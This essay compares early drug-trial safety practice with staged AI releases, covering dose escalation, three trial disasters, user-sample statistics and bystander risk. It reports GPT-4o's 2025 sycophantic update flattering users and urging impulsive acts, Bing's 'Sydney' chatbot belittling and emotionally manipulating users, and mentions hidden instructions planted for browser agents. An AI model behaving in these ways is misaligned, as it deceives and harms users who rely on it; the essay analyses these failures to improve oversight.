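Suppose the true rate of serious reactions at some dose is 10%. The chance that none of three patients has one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The chance that exactly one does, and that none of the next three do, is 24.3% × 72.9%, or 17.7%. The trial therefore raises the dose about 91% of the time. At a true rate of 50%, the same calculation gives 12.5% plus 4.7%, or about 17%.

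The last column of this table shows how often a trial would continue if six people took the drug and one serious reaction was enough to stop the trial, as it is with healthy volunteers.

| True rate of serious reactions | 3+3 rule escalates | Six subjects, stop at the first reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 20% | 71% | 26% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |

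About one time in six, the 3+3 rule lets investigators go beyond a dose that seriously harms half the people who take it. The usual defence of this high risk is that the patients are very ill and the drugs are toxic even when they work. The rule looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, an approach that the European Medicines Agency considers inappropriate for healthy volunteers. The stricter rule has a drawback too, since it would stop nearly half of trials at a dose that seriously harms 10% of people, but there is no need to make healthy people ill to find out how much cancer patients would tolerate.

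Under either rule, investigators can count only the reactions that have already happened. The percentages are based on the assumption that every reaction appears before investigators decide whether to continue, but in each of the three trials below, some reactions appeared later.

### TGN1412: six men in an hour

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody that activated immune cells called T cells. On 13 March 2006, Parexel, a contractor for the German company TeGenero, gave it to six healthy men and a placebo to two others at a unit in the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Later estimates suggested that this was enough to occupy about 90% of the drug's target in the men's bodies.

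The first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that five of the six developed a severe headache, none sooner than 50 minutes after his infusion. The first man therefore probably had no symptoms to report until 8:50 at the earliest, when the fifth was due to receive his dose.

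All six had back pain within 95 minutes and falling blood pressure within five hours. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, molecules that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All of them survived, after four to 21 days in intensive care.

Of the first two men treated that morning, one happened to receive the drug and the other a placebo, a pair that the current guideline would allow as sentinels. If the investigators had waited two hours before treating anyone else, they would have seen one man with a headache and an aching back, which might not have alarmed them enough to stop. After five hours, they would have seen his blood pressure fall. Waiting until the next day would almost certainly have spared the other five men who received the drug.

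Nobody had broken the rules. The UK regulator found that the drug was properly made and that the investigators had followed the approved protocol. The Royal Statistical Society reports that the regulator's medical assessor didn't question the interval between one man's dose and the next. The ethics committee asked about the size of the payments and about screening for tuberculosis and HIV, but not about giving eight people their infusions within two hours. The volunteers' information sheet said there would be a gap between doses "for practical reasons".

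The danger had also been foreseen. An immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, told the committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but that nobody could completely exclude it, and promised close monitoring of cytokine levels. But monitoring helps later subjects only if the results arrive before they are dosed. Blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions went to an outside laboratory, and the doctors didn't have the results as the men got worse.

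The Society suspects that the root cause was an earlier failure to investigate a surprising result. Experiments in rodents had led researchers to expect TGN1412 to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system, although its target is present on most T cells. Better laboratory work might have prevented the injuries altogether, but spacing the doses is the more useful lesson for other drugs because it would have limited the injuries even if everyone had remained wrong about the biology.

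The British government appointed an expert group led by Professor Gordon Duff, who chaired its medicines advisory commission. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group recommended that researchers testing novel, potentially riskier drugs give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else.

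### BIA 10-2474: the next morning's dose

Spacing doesn't help much when a drug becomes dangerous only after several doses. The drug BIA 10-2474, made by the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down substances in the body that resemble the active ingredients of cannabis. Bial hoped the drug would treat pain and anxiety. The contractor Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France.

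Earlier groups had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, or 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without a serious reaction. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 milligrams a day. One fell ill on the fifth day. IGAS (2016), the French government's social affairs inspectorate, reported that he entered hospital on the evening of 10 January. He later died. Four others developed serious neurological problems, and Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) reported that they had suffered brain damage.

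Biotrial gave the remaining volunteers another dose on the morning after the first man went to hospital, and stopped the trial that afternoon. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs* (2016) summarises the three major failings inspectors found. Biotrial had not kept itself properly informed about the sick man's condition. It had not told the other volunteers about him, so they had not given informed consent to continue. The French medicines agency, ANSM, did not hear about the case until 14 January.

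It isn't clear how much harm the extra dose did, since the others had already taken five. It also wasn't absurd to think that the first man's illness might have another cause, as most of the serious events in Pfizer's phase I trials did. But missing a dose does a healthy volunteer no harm, because he doesn't need the drug, so investigators should stop dosing first and look for the cause afterwards. Like Jesse Gelsinger, who never heard about earlier signs of liver injury, the volunteers in Rennes didn't know something that might have made them leave.

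An expert committee appointed by ANSM blamed the drug itself. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes, l'ANSM confirme la toxicité inexpliquée de la molécule* (2016) reports that the committee pointed to the drug's poor selectivity for its target enzyme and its probable build-up in the brain. The committee also criticised repeated doses far above those needed to block the enzyme completely.

It is uncertain whether build-up made the men ill. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* calls it an unlikely explanation. The article argues more convincingly that one person's unusual sensitivity can't explain what happened, because five of the six men fell ill.

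Animal tests had given some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, describes animals dying as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable one, and poor coordination and weakness even below toxic doses. Such tests are partly meant to find the doses that kill, so the deaths wouldn't have ruled out a human trial. But they make it harder to see why anyone needed to go so far beyond a dose that already had the full intended effect.

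### Fialuridine: harm that looked like hepatitis

The third trial took place earlier, in 1993, and its subjects were patients. Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health gave 15 people fialuridine, a treatment for chronic hepatitis B, which is a viral infection of the liver. The patients were due to take it for six months. After about 13 weeks, one of them went into hospital with liver failure, and the doctors stopped the drug for everyone. Several of the others still kept getting worse. In all, seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and two survived because they received liver transplants.

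Fialuridine had slowly damaged the patients' mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. Animal tests hadn't revealed this, and earlier human trials had lasted only two to four weeks. Some patients from those trials had become ill or died months after their last dose, but their doctors had attributed this to their hepatitis or other illnesses.

The mistake was easy to make because hepatitis B can destroy a liver on its own. Blood tests that showed liver damage could even look like a good sign, because the liver often becomes inflamed when the immune system begins to clear the virus. Liver damage in a healthy volunteer could not have been blamed on hepatitis, but it would be hard to justify giving a healthy person an antiviral drug for months. A comparison group of patients on placebo would have helped more, since seven liver failures on the drug and none on placebo would be difficult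 to attribute to the disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration criticised the investigators for how they had handled and reported earlier signs of harm, while a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, largely cleared them. Both positions are understandable. Each earlier death had a plausible explanation by itself, and the investigators were unlikely to see the pattern unless they considered the deaths together and assumed from the start that the drug was responsible.

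The more realistic response to harm this slow is to keep following the early subjects after they stop taking the drug, and to stop dosing later ones as soon as a problem appears. Waiting longer between doses isn't practical, because a trial with four groups and a three-month pause after each would take a year for the pauses alone. In Rennes the investigators had a warning and didn't act on it quickly enough, while the signs of harm from fialuridine appeared months late and looked like the disease it was meant to treat.

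### What the European guideline changed

The London trial led fairly directly to the first European guideline on the subject. A draft, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* (2007), would have created a special category of dangerous drugs. A drug could fall into it because of how it worked, what it targeted, or the lack of a good animal model. The draft gave drugs that stimulate CD28, the target of TGN1412, as an example. CORDIS's *EMEA issues draft guidelines on clinical trials for potentially high-risk drugs* notes that the agency recommended using MABEL rather than the usual NOAEL to choose the first dose of such drugs.

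The final version dropped the category. According to PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* (2007), companies were instead to identify each drug's risk factors and plan for them, as the industry had suggested. The guideline was due to take effect on 1 September 2007.

This was probably the right decision, even if it could look like a concession to companies, because a company whose drug escaped the label would have had less reason to be careful. BIA 10-2474 might well have escaped it, since it belonged to a class of drugs with a good record. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm, and that American and European regulators eventually concluded that the toxicity was specific to Bial's molecule.

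The draft's more serious gap was that it covered only the first single dose and the first series of rising single doses, while the men in Rennes fell ill after repeated doses. Meanwhile, companies had started to combine several studies in one protocol, so that single doses, repeated doses and tests of the effect of food could follow one another quickly or overlap. The European Medicines Agency cited both this change and the accident in Rennes as reasons for revising the guideline.

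The revision, adopted in July 2017 and in force since February 2018, extends the guidance to these combined protocols. It expects sentinel dosing in groups that take repeated doses as well as in those that take a single dose. The people who decide whether a trial moves on must first put their conclusions in writing, and the company should consider including experts from outside the study.

Two other provisions seem to address what went wrong in Rennes. If a serious reaction occurs, the company should inform investigators and participants as soon as possible, and always before the next planned dose. When setting the maximum exposure, the company should consider the point at which the drug has completely blocked or activated its target, since a higher dose is then unlikely to do more good. Healthy volunteers' doses should generally stay within the range that has the intended effect.

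The guideline offers less protection against slow harm like fialuridine's. A protocol must say how long investigators will follow subjects, allowing for delayed reactions, and they should follow them for longer if the drug's effects persist. But the company still has to guess how long is enough. Many other rules also allow exceptions that the company can justify scientifically. Drugs differ so much that some flexibility is unavoidable, but the guideline's value then depends heavily on regulators being willing to reject a poor justification. That is not guaranteed, since in 2006 the British regulator approved a protocol that gave six men an untested antibody within an hour.

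### Kimmelman's ensembles and their boundaries

Whether a dose is safe depends partly on how often and for how long people take it. In Rennes, a single dose of 100 milligrams caused no serious reaction, and neither did 20 milligrams a day for ten days, but 50 milligrams a day injured most of the group within about a week. Fialuridine seemed tolerable for a few weeks but was lethal after three months.

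Kimmelman explains this by arguing that early trials test an "intervention ensemble", a drug together with everything that has to go with it. The dose is one part of the ensemble. Others include timing, length of treatment, the kind of patient, other medicines and the monitoring that catches side effects.

Investigators start in what he calls ignorance. They don't know all the possible outcomes, so they can't give them sensible probabilities. Early trials are supposed to turn this ignorance into risk, where the likely outcomes are known and have rough odds. To do that, investigators have to find a combination that seems to work and learn where it stops working, which he calls its boundaries.

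Telaprevir, a drug for hepatitis C, shows why the combination matters. On its own, it reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, but the virus soon returned in most patients. When investigators added two standard medicines, the improvement lasted. If they had varied only the dose, the company could have abandoned a useful drug.

The developers of the cancer drug cetuximab did not look for the boundary of who could benefit from it. Before approval, they tested it only in bowel cancer patients whose tumours had the protein it targets, on the reasonable theory that these were the patients it would help. Doctors later found that patients' responses had no relation to the presence of the protein. The trials had left out people the drug could have helped, and after its approval in 2004 doctors were unsure whom to treat with an expensive medicine.

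Under this theory, researchers have to give somebody too much of a drug to find the upper limit of its dose. Kimmelman accepts that trials with a substantial risk of death and no therapeutic purpose can sometimes be ethical. Fisher and Walker go further and describe the goal of phase I trials in healthy people as "precisely to induce harm" to learn about safety.

That seems to overstate what such trials need to do. A drug has at least two upper limits, the dose above which it does no more good and the dose above which it does serious harm. Healthy volunteers can help find the first without going near the second. The investigators in Rennes had already passed the dose that fully blocked the enzyme, so they could learn only about side effects at doses patients would probably never need by continuing. In Kimmelman's own diagram of a well-run trial, investigators stop once they have good reason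 to believe they have passed the upper limit of the useful range, well before the risk becomes unjustifiable.

He also admits that exploring more dimensions takes more money and more careful coordination, and that a company that can afford only one trial may have to bet on one or two combinations. But because dose is only one dimension, his theory can cover treatments without a dose, such as a new operation, and perhaps AI systems.

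The theory also suggests that the right first subjects can change during a research programme. The company Geron planned to inject cells derived from embryonic stem cells into people with recent spinal cord injuries, because they were more likely to benefit than people injured long before. Critics objected that some of these patients might recover a little without treatment, and that side effects could prevent this. Kimmelman suggests that Geron might have started with people injured long before, who had less to lose, to learn how to deliver the cells and whether the procedure was safe. It could then have moved to recently injured patients to answer the questions that required them. This is a better plan than either side's, provided that the first group understands that its main purpose is to make the treatment safer for the second.

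## What a small first group of AI users can reveal

Kimmelman points out that investigators test a whole combination, of which the dose is only one part. This applies well to AI, which has no single equivalent of a dose. A developer who wants to start low can limit how many people use a system, how long they use it, what it can access, how much it does without asking, or how capable it is. These limits protect people in different ways, and relaxing some of them is much easier to undo than relaxing others.

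### Five things a developer can raise

Most companies that release a product gradually do so by adding users in steps, and they can reduce the number again if they host the system themselves. Adding users exposes more people and makes it more likely that one of them will run into a fault. It mostly isn't like raising the dose in a drug trial, because a volunteer doesn't get more of the drug when somebody else joins.

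Hours of use are closer to a dose. In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group test a chatbot in its Bing search engine, apparently without a cap on conversation length. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long chats could confuse the model, so the company limited testers to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Neowin reported that Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 within days, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported a later increase to 10 and 120. These increases were much like dose escalation in a drug trial, except that the first testers had apparently started with no limit.

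Developers can also grant tools and permissions in steps. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users of the browser pilot could revoke Claude's access to a website at any time, though revoking it wouldn't restore an email Claude had already deleted.

Users of the pilot could adjust autonomy separately by choosing an experimental mode in which Claude asked for approval less often. Anthropic ran all its safety tests in that mode, a sensible precaution similar to giving animals a higher dose than the first human subjects will get. But the setting is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a user who approves every request without reading it makes the system almost fully autonomous.

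Capability is the hardest to raise gradually, because a new model may improve at many things at once. If something goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can restore the old version, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

Researchers can vary some traits of a model more smoothly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). Users' attachment peaked at around +0.5, possibly because the warmest version displayed so much emotion that it put people off. A developer who halved the warmth of the warmest version would therefore have made users more attached. Drug investigators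 usually assume that harm rises with the dose, but developers can't assume this about a chatbot's personality.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Developers seldom publish how much each early user uses a new product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare study that measured this, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 110 people.

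After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who had used a voice version of the chatbot were slightly less lonely at the end, and less emotionally dependent on it, than people who had typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavier use. People who spent longer with any version were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot.

This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers set only a minimum time, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Adjusting for time also makes the comparison between voice and text harder to interpret, because the voice affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text.

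Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

The doses were also low. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion bot for three hours every night.

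A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. To study heavy users, the researchers followed about 6,000 people who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day. ChatGPT then had 400 million weekly users, so a developer who picked 1,000 of them at random would almost certainly have missed all 6,000.

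### How many users it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose a product harms a share *p* of its users, and each user's risk is independent of the others'. The chance that one user escapes harm is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* users all escape, and the developer sees no harm, is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

OpenAI's figure for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%, used here for illustration. If a problem is that rare, the chance of seeing no case among 1,000 users is 0.9993^1,000, or about 50%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 4,300 users.

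The table shows the chance that a first group will include at least one case.

| Users | Harm to 1% | Harm to 0.07% | Harm to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |
| 4,300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 35% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A group of 1,000 therefore reliably reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. These figures are optimistic because they assume the developer hears about every case. If it hears about only half, it needs about 8,600 users for a 95% chance of hearing about at least one case at the 0.07% rate.

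The risk to each user may also rise as a product gains users, much as a drug's risk can rise with the dose. Criminals have little reason to plant hidden instructions for a browser assistant that 1,000 people use, but much more reason once millions use it. So a pilot with few or no attacks is weak evidence about attacks after a full launch.

Seeing a case is also much easier than knowing that the product caused it. If an agent deletes a user's emails, the developer's logs can show what happened, so one case is enough to establish the cause. One case of psychosis isn't enough, because some users would have an episode without the product. Suppose that 0.07% of users would have one during the study anyway, and that a harmful product would double this rate. Among 4,300 users, the developer should expect about three cases if the product is harmless and about six if it is harmful. But the developer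 would still see six or more cases about 8% of the time with a harmless product, and three or fewer about 15% of the time with a harmful one.

To tell these rates apart, the developer needs a comparison group. By the usual standard (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), each group would need about 34,000 people. If the product raised the rate by only a fifth, each would need more than 600,000. Doctors in the fialuridine trial also struggled to tell the drug's harm from the effects of disease, but nearly half of their patients had liver failure, which made the harm far easier to detect than if a chatbot harmed one user in 1,500.

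### Warnings that didn't stop a launch

Small groups do sometimes give a warning. OpenAI received one before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company had to weigh these impressions against figures that favoured a launch, and it relied on the figures. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and the next day began restoring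 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly judging the update by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the problem. As Weidinger and colleagues warn, checking a complex system part by part can't show that the whole is safe.

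OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. These changes seem right. Some vague complaints will turn out to be mistaken, and a company that cancelled an update over each one would release very little, but it could delay the update for a week to find out what the testers had noticed.

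Microsoft's mistake with Bing was more basic, because the executive in charge apparently didn't know about the complaints. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes posts on a Microsoft forum from people who had tested a chatbot in India in 2022. The chatbot had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the users were talking about.

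After the February 2023 launch, the new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and that he wasn't happily married (Fortune, 2023). Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" during earlier testing. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft said it had begun the Indian tests in late 2020 with earlier models, so the complaints don't prove that the Indian testers had encountered the same fault in the same system. But the complaints were a good reason to check the new system for it.

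During the limited preview in 2023, people outside Microsoft found a problem with long chats, and the company responded by capping them. Microsoft's follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, explains that the company wouldn't typically come across such long chats in internal testing.

### Who signs up first

The first people to try a product can differ greatly from later users. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, roughly 80% of its weekly users had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names the researchers could classify, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. By May 2025, use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The study excluded minors, so it can't show when children started using ChatGPT in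 large numbers.

Suppose a fault harms 0.3% of women and no men. A group of 1,000 users with 200 women has a 45% chance of including at least one case, while a group of the same size with 520 women has a 79% chance. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found that women were socialising less than men after four weeks with the chatbot. This result was exploratory and may not hold up, but it would have been harder to detect in a mostly male group.

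People also change how they use a product. In its account of the sycophancy update, OpenAI says people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A developer could recruit a perfectly balanced first group and still miss harm from a use that isn't common yet.

Protecting the first users can also make them less representative. For its browser pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers weren't set up for safety-critical or sensitive work. That was sensible for the first 1,000 users, but it meant the pilot could reveal little about what would happen to a bookkeeper with access to clients' accounts. A second group should probably include some people in that position, with extra protection.

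### Harm that builds up slowly

Testing with a large, varied group can still miss a harm that takes months to appear. Kirk and colleagues found changes that a single session would not have shown. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions.

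After a month, the warm versions had produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health, but they had made people more interested in future AI companionship. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the model's warmth made no clear difference to this interest a month later. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have preferred the warm model and missed both the lack of measurable benefit and the increased interest in companionship.

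Trials that introduce people to a chatbot also can't show what years of use have already done. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for 14 days and the rest for one. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a difference remained two weeks after the study. The effect was larger among people who had had their accounts longer, but it didn't depend on daily time spent with AI.

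Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. A company testing a productivity tool would have had little reason to ask its first users whether they were lonely. Even if it had asked, it might have found nothing, because all of them would have been new to the tool.

The effect was small, however, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. The study also admitted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week. That could have excluded the most dependent users, who may be the most affected.

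Other studies of slow harm disagree. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with bots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep seeking company from bots. Only the longer study found signs of harm, but the studies' different methods could explain this as easily as the extra time.

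### Randomised trials and the release calendar

Random assignment makes it much easier to separate a product's effect from what would have happened anyway. But good trials take longer than companies usually wait. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helped 153 novices with biology lab work. It gave some AI models and the rest only the internet. During the eight-week trial, developers launched four new leading models.

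In an essay published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year preparing and running it.

The study was probably worth the trouble. AI models had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they did not significantly affect whether novices completed the core tasks. This surprised most of the specialists who had made predictions. The result could understate how much AI can help a skilled user, since 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to get help with an experiment that had gone wrong.

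The essay proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. This could work for a hosted model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards when a trial reveals a problem. The results would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for a harm too serious to risk for even a few months.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of other problems. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, the developer may update the model halfway through, and the volunteers may differ from eventual users. The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new claims about cause and effect, a p-value of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect.) The main loneliness result from Zhao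 and colleagues had a p-value of 0.028, so it wouldn't qualify. It still deserves attention, but somebody should repeat the study before companies redesign products because of it.

Developers can avoid much of the delay by randomising the release itself. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, did this with an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others it ran silently, so researchers could see when it would have raised an alert. By watching clinicians at work, the researchers also found that slow computer systems often delayed the tool's advice, a problem they hadn't seen in testing before the rollout.

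A company that already plans to release a feature to 10% of its willing users first could choose that 10% at random and compare them with those still waiting. But the comparison would miss harms that develop slowly unless the company kept some people waiting for months.

### Records that would show what staging catches

Outsiders can't tell how often a staged release catches a serious fault, because developers publish only isolated stories and test results. For each stage, a developer could report how many people took part, how long they used the system, what permissions they gave it, and how many were harmed. It could then list the serious faults that appeared after general release and search the records from the earlier stages for signs of them.

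If there were usually signs, as there were with the GPT-4o update, giving testers more power to delay a launch would help more than larger previews. If there were usually no signs, the developer could check why. It could then recruit more people if the faults had been too rare for a group of that size, recruit different people if the faults had affected people unlike the first users, or wait longer if the faults had taken longer to appear than the preview lasted.

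The list should also include faults that developers found and fixed during a preview, with the number of users who had encountered each one by then. Otherwise the list would contain only failures, and even a very good preview would look useless.

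## Who answers for harm to people who never took part

Even complete records of what happened to early users would leave out the people those users harmed. Most drug trials put few people outside the trial at risk, but some medical research does endanger bystanders, and ethicists have argued for about twenty years over what researchers owe them.

### When a subject can infect other people

Some vaccines contain a weakened live virus, which a vaccinated person can shed and pass on. In 2017 researchers in Antwerp gave two new oral polio vaccines to people for the first time. They kept 30 healthy volunteers in a purpose-built unit called Poliopolis for about 28 days (Van Damme, De Coster and colleagues, 2019, *The safety and immunogenicity of two novel live attenuated monovalent (serotype 2)*).

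The researchers chose volunteers partly by whom they might infect. They turned away people who handled food for a living, and people who lived or worked with unvaccinated infants or anyone with a weakened immune system. They also excluded anyone planning a trip to the Netherlands, where some religious communities have low vaccination rates. Two psychologists checked whether the volunteers could cope with confinement and with each other.

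Even so, some people were still shedding virus when they left. In one of the two groups, about a quarter shed it for 36 days or longer. The researchers asked them to stay in Belgium and gave them chemical toilets and containers for infectious waste.

In human challenge trials, researchers infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that strictly isolating the volunteers can reduce the risk to outsiders to near zero, so researchers don't need outsiders' consent, though the isolation is a heavy burden on the volunteers. Researchers can also protect outsiders by running malaria studies in places without the mosquitoes that spread the disease.

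Transplants from animals raise the same problem for much longer, because a pig virus could in theory adapt to its human host and spread. In October 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration halted all trials of pig tissue until their sponsors could test for a retrovirus that pigs carry in their DNA. The US Public Health Service's guideline (PHS, 2001) calls for long-term or lifelong monitoring of recipients and for counselling their close contacts about infection. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that no trial of pig tissue has transmitted this retrovirus to a person.

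Lifelong monitoring conflicts with a subject's right to leave a study at any time. This conflict can continue after a transplant fails, because someone whose pig kidney fails can go back to dialysis, and *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* notes that removing the organ doesn't necessarily end the need for monitoring. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, thinks the conflict disappears in practice, since patients who abandon their doctors and medicines will lose the organ and die, but this argument doesn't cover patients who can survive on dialysis.

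### What researchers owe a bystander

According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, American rules set no specific limit on the risks that a study can impose on non-participants and don't require their consent. The main exception is for fetuses.

Jonathan Kimmelman, who developed the theory of intervention ensembles, has argued since 2005 that bystanders deserve more protection. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) describes his position in its account of a workshop held by OHRP, the US office that oversees research on people. He counts only harm that the research itself does to identifiable people or groups, not harm that others later do with its findings. He would have ethics committees ask whether a study endangers bystanders and whether anyone is already managing that danger properly. If not, the committee should examine the investigators' own plan. It could then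 demand changes, have the investigators inform the community, or treat the people at risk as subjects who must give consent. He also wants researchers to track and report any harm to bystanders.

Seema Shah came to this subject when she chaired a panel advising the US National Institutes of Health on a plan to infect healthy volunteers with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. Nobody knew how long the volunteers could pass the virus on, or by what routes. The panel wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero, which the researchers couldn't promise. According to the Hastings Center's summary, the panel concluded that such a trial might be justifiable in principle but wasn't at the time, because it might not speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk.

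At the 2021 workshop, Shah argued that unusual risks call for particular caution because people can't guard against them. Somebody who has never been to a country with Zika has no reason to suspect that a new partner is carrying it. She would generally protect bystanders as much as research subjects, and would cap the risk to both.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, who served on the Zika panel, later questioned its standard of near-zero risk to bystanders. Researchers may sometimes study people without their consent if the risk is no greater than that of daily life, and she saw no reason to protect bystanders more than those subjects. Applying the daily-life limit to bystanders is more practical, but it could allow more risk to people who already face more, such as those who live beside a busy road.

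Few of these writers think that every bystander must consent. Researchers often can't identify the people at risk, and asking them could reveal a subject's illness. Hawthorne and colleagues reject bystander consent as a condition for receiving an animal organ, since it would let other people decide about a patient's treatment. They would teach close contacts about the risks and symptoms instead. This seems right for a spouse or a flatmate, but education can't reach a stranger on a bus. For strangers, a limit on risk has to take the place of consent. (Van de Poel reaches a similar view about technologies with collective risks.)

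The writers disagree most about who should review the risk. "The problem is that no one is on the hook," Shah says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues propose that funding agencies take the lead. The agencies would look for studies that put defenceless bystanders at substantial risk, and for studies with contentious risks and very uncertain value to society. A small group of outside reviewers would then publish an opinion on each study.

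Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, argues that ethics committees are the wrong bodies to protect people outside a study. They can't make general policy, and they don't review research that involves no human subjects, however dangerous it is to outsiders. They might also judge risks to bystanders by standards meant for people who have consented. He wants representative institutions to set the rules. At a workshop fourteen years later, he still found these objections powerful but asked what other institution could do the job.

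Hausman's objections are even stronger for AI, because ethics committees don't review most AI development. Shah's solution doesn't transfer easily to AI, because the largest developers use private money, so no public agency can refuse to fund them.

### Elaine Herzberg

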